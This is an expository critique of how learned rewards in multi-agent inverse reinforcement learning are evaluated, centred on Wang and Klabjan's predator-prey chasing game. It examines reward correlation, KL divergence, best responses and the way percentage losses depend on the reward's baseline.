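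The comparison can still mislead if one reward is harder to optimise than the other. The evaluator can check for this by also scoring the policies under the inferred reward. If the demonstrator's policy scores higher by that reward than the policy trained on it, the solver has failed. When all the players' policies are new, the evaluator can instead compute their Nash gap under both rewards. In the earlier example of rock-paper-scissors with every sign reversed and scissors forbidden, both players throw rock. Neither could gain by switching under the inferred reward, so the solver succeeded, but under the true reward either could gain 1 by throwing paper.

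In large games, the best responses also come from a solver. Fu and colleagues tested their method on keep-away and estimated the Nash gap under the true reward by training each player further. The learned policies had an average gap of 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the demonstrators and 41.3 for random play. But the learned player trying to reach the landmark scored −6.50, below the demonstrator's −3.84. Either the policies had reached a different equilibrium or the extra training had missed better deviations. They warn that their estimate depends on the optimiser.

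The evaluator should also train new policies from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail for a new one, as AIRL's rewards did in the maze. How badly it fails depends on the reward model's design and training data.

Stopping the solver early can also hide a flaw in the reward, so a good result after short training needs checking with a longer run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The new policies were close to optimal in all three, but in glucose monitoring performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

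## The chasing game: four measures of one learned reward

Wang and Klabjan presented their method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018 and tested it on the chasing game. They inferred a reward, solved the game under it, and checked the result in four ways: trained best responses, the reward's correlation with the true one, the KL divergence between policies, and play against an equilibrium policy. The learned policies played well, although the learned reward correlated only moderately with the true one.

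### The game and the demonstrations

The chasing game has two predators and two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. At each step, every player stays put or moves one square up, down, left or right, and players can share a square. This gives 390,625 states and 25 joint actions for each side.

Each prey's distance to its nearest predator is counted in moves, and D is the larger of the two distances. The predators receive −D at every step and the prey receive D. If one prey is 5 moves from its nearest predator and the other is 3 moves away, the predators get −5. Two predators who chase the same prey do badly, because the other prey can walk away. Catching a prey does not end the game, and γ is 0.9.

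To produce demonstrations, Wang and Klabjan first trained equilibrium policies on the true reward, then added random errors to the players' moves. With probability ε, a player's move turned 90° to one side, and a player who meant to stay put moved in a random direction. They recorded separate demonstrations with ε at 5%, 10% and 20%. All four players made their intended moves in 81%, 66% and 41% of steps respectively.

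The record for ε = 10% contains 32,000 sequences of ten steps, or 320,000 states. Wang and Klabjan consider this adequate because it is close to the number of states in the game. But some states recur in the record, and even if the recorded states were independent and equally likely, about 44% of the game's states would be missing from it.

### The training objective

The algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrators do almost as well as equilibrium players. Let f* and g* be the equilibrium policies of predators and prey under a candidate reward R, and let fᴱ and gᴱ be the demonstrators' policies. The objective is

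$$\min_R\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[V^{f^*,\,g^E}(s;R)-V^{f^E,\,g^*}(s;R)\Big],$$

where V is the predators' expected score under R.

Suppose that under some candidate reward, equilibrium predators score −20 against equilibrium prey and −18 against the demonstrators' prey, while the demonstrators' predators score −23 against equilibrium prey. The objective is then −18 − (−23) = 5. The prey's mistakes account for 2 of this and the predators' for 3, each a head-to-head loss under the inferred reward. The objective can't exceed the total the demonstrators could gain by deviating, which Goktas and colleagues minimise, because a best response exploits mistakes at least as much as an equilibrium opponent does.

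The demonstrators' policies are unknown in states missing from the record, so the algorithm can't play them for a whole game. It lets a demonstrator choose only the first action, and the current equilibrium policies play the rest of a 50-step game. In practice, the objective therefore measures the loss from single actions. If no action loses more than c, the loss over an endless game is at most c/(1 − γ), or 10c.

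To rule out a reward of zero, Wang and Klabjan add a penalty that also serves as the prior:

$$\phi=0.25\Big(\operatorname{cov}(R,\bar D)+\big|\mathbb{E}R\big|+\big|\operatorname{var}R-5\big|\Big).$$

D̄ is the average of the four predator-prey distances. The first term favours rewards that fall as this average rises, the second keeps the mean reward near 0, and the third stops the reward from shrinking to nothing. The penalty thus builds in the fact that distance matters, but not the rule that determines D. The reward network trains on this penalty alone for 5,000 iterations before it trains on any demonstrations.

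The main training lasts 500,000 iterations, each of which improves the policies under the current reward. After every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm estimates how much the two sides could gain in total by switching to best responses. If that total is below 3, it updates the reward 20 times, so the reward changes at most 10,000 times.

### What the four measures found

The best-response curves compare the learned policies' scores against each other with their scores against opponents trained to beat them, both under the inferred reward. The two scores stayed close for most of training. A total gain of 3 is 0.3 per step, which is small for a reward whose standard deviation the penalty pushes towards 2.2. The curves show that the solver worked even though the reward kept changing, but not that the reward was right, since an algorithm can solve the wrong game just as well.

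The inferred reward's correlation with the true one was 0.65 for ε = 5%, 0.68 for 10% and 0.66 for 20%. (Wang and Klabjan's text gives 0.65 for the 10% record, but their table gives 0.68.) Two rival methods, the zero-sum method of Lin and colleagues and a decentralised method, assume that the demonstrators play an equilibrium. Neither achieved a correlation above 0.28.

Wang and Klabjan measured the KL divergence on 64 randomly sampled states. The final policies were closer to the reference than the policies from iteration 20,000 or random play were. The divergences were similar for all three levels of noise.

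In the fourth test, each learned policy played against the other side's reference policy under the true reward. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the equilibrium score. The random-play row comes from Wang and Klabjan's test of their equilibrium solver. In that test, the predators averaged −20.3 when both sides used equilibrium policies, −41.1 when the predators moved at random, and −14.9 when the prey moved at random.

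| Method | Noise in demonstrations | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Klabjan | 5% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Wang and Klabjan | 10% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Wang and Klabjan | 20% | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Zero-sum method | 5% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Zero-sum method | 10% | 44.3% | 33.5% |
| Zero-sum method | 20% | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| Decentralised method | 5% | 197.0% | 38.9% |
| Decentralised method | 10% | 100.0% | 41.9% |
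| Decentralised method | 20% | 200.1% | 40.9% |
| Random play | – | 102% | 27% |

Noise most clearly affected the zero-sum method's predators, whose loss nearly tripled as the error rate rose from 5% to 20%. This is expected, since the method treats every recorded move as optimal. The loss of Wang and Klabjan's predators hardly changed, which supports the paper's main claim that its method tolerates imperfect demonstrators.

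A loss of 33% is worse than the 27% lost by prey that move at random, so both rivals' prey did worse than random. The decentralised method's predators were about as bad as random ones at 10% noise and far worse at the other two noise levels.

These results are weak evidence against the rival methods in their original form. The zero-sum method would have needed a quadratic program with about 400,000 variables and 20 million constraints, so Wang and Klabjan rewrote both rivals to use neural networks. They also limited the decentralised method to ten rounds of training to save time, and it still took more than three times as long as the others. They suspect it performed worse because it could compare only a small number of policies in ten rounds. Running both the original and rewritten methods on a smaller game would show how much of the failure comes from the rewriting.

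### Why a moderate correlation can go with good play

Correlation ignores the reward's scale and offset, which don't affect play in the chasing game. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still compares inferred and true rewards by Pearson and Spearman correlation for this reason. In the chasing game, noisier demonstrations produced rewards with a smaller range, but the correlations and the predators' play stayed about the same. The range probably shrank because a smaller reward also reduces the penalty for each mistake, which improves the objective.

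The moderate correlation reflects a real difference between the two rewards. Potential shaping can ruin a correlation without affecting play, but it doesn't explain this one. A shaping term depends on the next state, while this reward network takes only the current state as input. Because players can stay put or move, every state leads to itself and to its neighbours, so the shaping term can be independent of the next state only if the potential function has the same value everywhere.

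Such differences can cancel out over a game. A correlation of 0.65 means the true reward accounts for 42% of the variance in the inferred one. If the rest is random error, independent from one state to the next, its standard deviation is about 1.5 in the same units as D, whose standard deviation over all states is 1.25. With γ = 0.9, such errors would typically shift the total score of a game by 1.5/√(1 − 0.81), or about 3.4. Predators who stay one move closer throughout gain 10, so the better policy would usually still have the higher score under the inferred reward.

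Errors that many states share do not cancel, as the average distance in Wang and Klabjan's prior shows. When the two prey sit in opposite corners, a predator's distances to them add up to 8 moves from anywhere on the grid, so the average distance is 4 wherever the predators stand. A reward based on that average gives the predators no reason to approach, although under the true reward one should go to each prey, which brings D down to 0.

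Yet this reward, the average distance, has a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with D over all 390,625 states, higher than the 0.65 to 0.68 of the learned rewards. Correlation alone would therefore favour the prior over the rewards learned from the demonstrations. The exact figures depend on the sample of states, but a correlation of about 0.65 is no evidence that the demonstrations improved the reward.

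Differences between the methods' correlations also poorly predict how well the predators play. With 20% noise, the two rivals' correlations were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.11, but one method's predators lost 68.5% and the other's lost 200.1%. With 10% noise, the zero-sum method's correlation was practically zero, yet its predators lost less than they did with 20% noise.

### What the early policies say about the prior

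To check whether the prior already contained the answer, Wang and Klabjan looked at the policies from iteration 20,000, when the solver was already working well but the demonstrations had barely changed the reward. Under these policies, the prey went to two opposite corners and stayed there, while the predators settled on the diagonal between them.

This is equilibrium play for the average distance. The prey guarantee an average of 4 by taking opposite corners. The predators can hold it to 4 by standing on any two squares that mirror each other across the centre, because the distances from any square to the two predators then add up to at most 8 moves.

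After 500,000 iterations, the predators pursued separate prey, apart from occasional mistakes such as standing still. The early policies also did much worse against the reference under the true reward. The prior alone therefore does not produce good play, and the algorithm must have learned something about the rule behind D from the demonstrations.

The check doesn't show how the method would do with a worse prior, because the penalty includes distance, the only thing that matters in this game. Wang and Klabjan mention that the zero-sum method did drastically worse when they dropped the penalty from one of its two training phases, so a prior can matter a great deal. They could test how much their own method depends on the prior by training it once without the covariance term and once with a prior based on something irrelevant, such as the predators' distance from the centre.

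It would also help to report the reward's correlation throughout training, as Yu and colleagues did for their landmark-covering task. If the correlation started near 0.74 and ended at 0.65 while play improved, the final value would be weak evidence of what the algorithm had learned.

Repeated runs would show how much of any change is due to chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers rewards from people's choices in a pedestrian task and a highway task, and rewards from different runs of the same method correlate at only about 0.80 to 0.88. If runs in the chasing game varied that much, the difference between 0.65 and 0.68 would not be evidence of a real change.

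### Percentage losses depend on the zero point

With 10% noise, the learned predators scored 2.1 points below the equilibrium score of −20.3, a loss of 10.3%. The percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline for the reward. Because the game never ends, adding a constant c to the predators' reward at every step and subtracting it from the prey's doesn't change how either side should play. It raises every predator score by c/(1 − γ), or 10c, which changes the percentage but not the 2.1-point difference.

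| Predators' reward per step | Equilibrium score | Learned policy's score | Loss in points | Loss as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −D | −20.3 | −22.4 | 2.1 | 10.3% |
| 1 − D | −10.3 | −12.4 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 2 − D | −0.3 | −2.4 | 2.1 | 700% |
| 8 − D | 59.7 | 57.6 | 2.1 | 3.5% |

A designer could just as naturally have chosen the reward in the last row as the one in the first, since 8 is the greatest possible distance on the grid and 8 − D measures how close the predators are. If the constant were 2.03, the equilibrium score would be zero and the percentage undefined.

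The constant doesn't change the ranking of two methods tested on the same side of the same game, because their percentages have the same denominator. The percentage is misleading when someone uses it to call a loss small or to compare losses across games.

A better denominator is the gap between equilibrium play and random play, because a constant added to every score cancels out of it. Random predators score 20.8 points below equilibrium predators, and the learned ones lost 2.1 to 2.7 points, or 10% to 13% of that gap. Random prey score only 5.4 points below equilibrium prey, and the learned prey lost 0.9 to 1.9 points, or 17% to 35%. Relative to random play, the algorithm learned the predators' side better than the prey's, which reverses the ranking based on the original percentages.

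The prey's losses also grew with the noise, from 0.9 points to 1.4 and then 1.9. Wang and Klabjan describe the play as nearly the same at all three levels. With 64 games per policy, a one-point difference is statistically significant only if single-game scores have a standard deviation below about 2.9. Calculating the expected scores exactly would remove this uncertainty.

### Demonstrations copied from the reference

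The demonstrators are the reference policies with random errors added. The errors are equally likely to go left or right, and they don't depend on the state or on how much reward they lose. The average play over many games therefore indicates the equilibrium policy. But human errors are often systematic, like the overbidding in Nisan and Noti's auctions. If both predators tended to chase whichever prey was nearer, the algorithm might infer that the farther prey didn't matter, and a longer record would strengthen that conclusion.

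*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how much a wrong model of the demonstrators distorts the inferred reward, and whether the KL divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour limits that error. In the chasing game, an experimenter could test this directly with demonstrators whose errors are biased but lose as much reward on average as the random ones. A stronger test would use recordings of people playing the game and still score the learned policy under the true reward.

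### One solver for both policies

The same adversarial training, with the same kind of network and the same inputs, produced the reference policies, the policies behind the demonstrations and the learned policies. If this training tends to miss some line of play, both the learned policy and its opponent will probably miss it, and neither the KL divergence nor the score will reveal the weakness. The trained best responses may miss it too, because they use the same kind of network.

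Wang and Klabjan published best-response curves under the true reward only for the reference policies. The curves for the learned policies use the inferred reward. Their exploitability in the true game is therefore unknown, though the loss of 2.1 points against the reference gives a lower bound.

The game is small enough to settle this by computing exact best responses under the true reward, without a neural network. The reference policy can be exact as well. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping two teammates, leaves the game unchanged, so the 390,625 states reduce to 13,537 distinct positions. Each sweep of Shapley's iteration then requires solving 13,537 matrix games. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps, or about 900,000 small linear programs.

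The KL divergence also counts differences between equally good moves, such as the first steps of two routes of the same length. Running the solver twice on the true reward and measuring the divergence between the two resulting policies would show how far apart policies can be even when the reward is correct.

### Random states and the states of play

The 64 states for the KL divergence come from the whole game, not just the states that good players tend to reach. D averages 3.0 in a random state. When the two reference policies play each other, their score of −20.3 implies a discounted average of about 2.0, even with the random starting positions included. The predators in a typical game are therefore close to the prey, where one wrong step can let a prey escape, whereas in many random states they are far away and the direction to move is obvious.

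The learned policy could match the reference well when the players are far apart but badly when they are close, and the random sample would give too much weight to states where they are far apart. To check, the evaluator can measure the divergence again on states from three sources: games between the reference policies, games between a learned policy and the reference, and games against the best response. If the divergence is much higher in games against the best response than in the other two, the best response is probably steering play into states where the learned policy is weak.

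All four measures also use the original grid and rules. Wang and Klabjan give transfer to other tasks as a reason for inferring a reward, but they didn't test it. Fu and colleagues found that rewards that explain the recorded play can fail against new opponents. A simple test would be to block a few squares, solve the new game under both the inferred reward and the true one, and compare the resulting policies under the true reward. If the inferred reward had captured the rule behind D, the policies it produces should lose little in the changed game.
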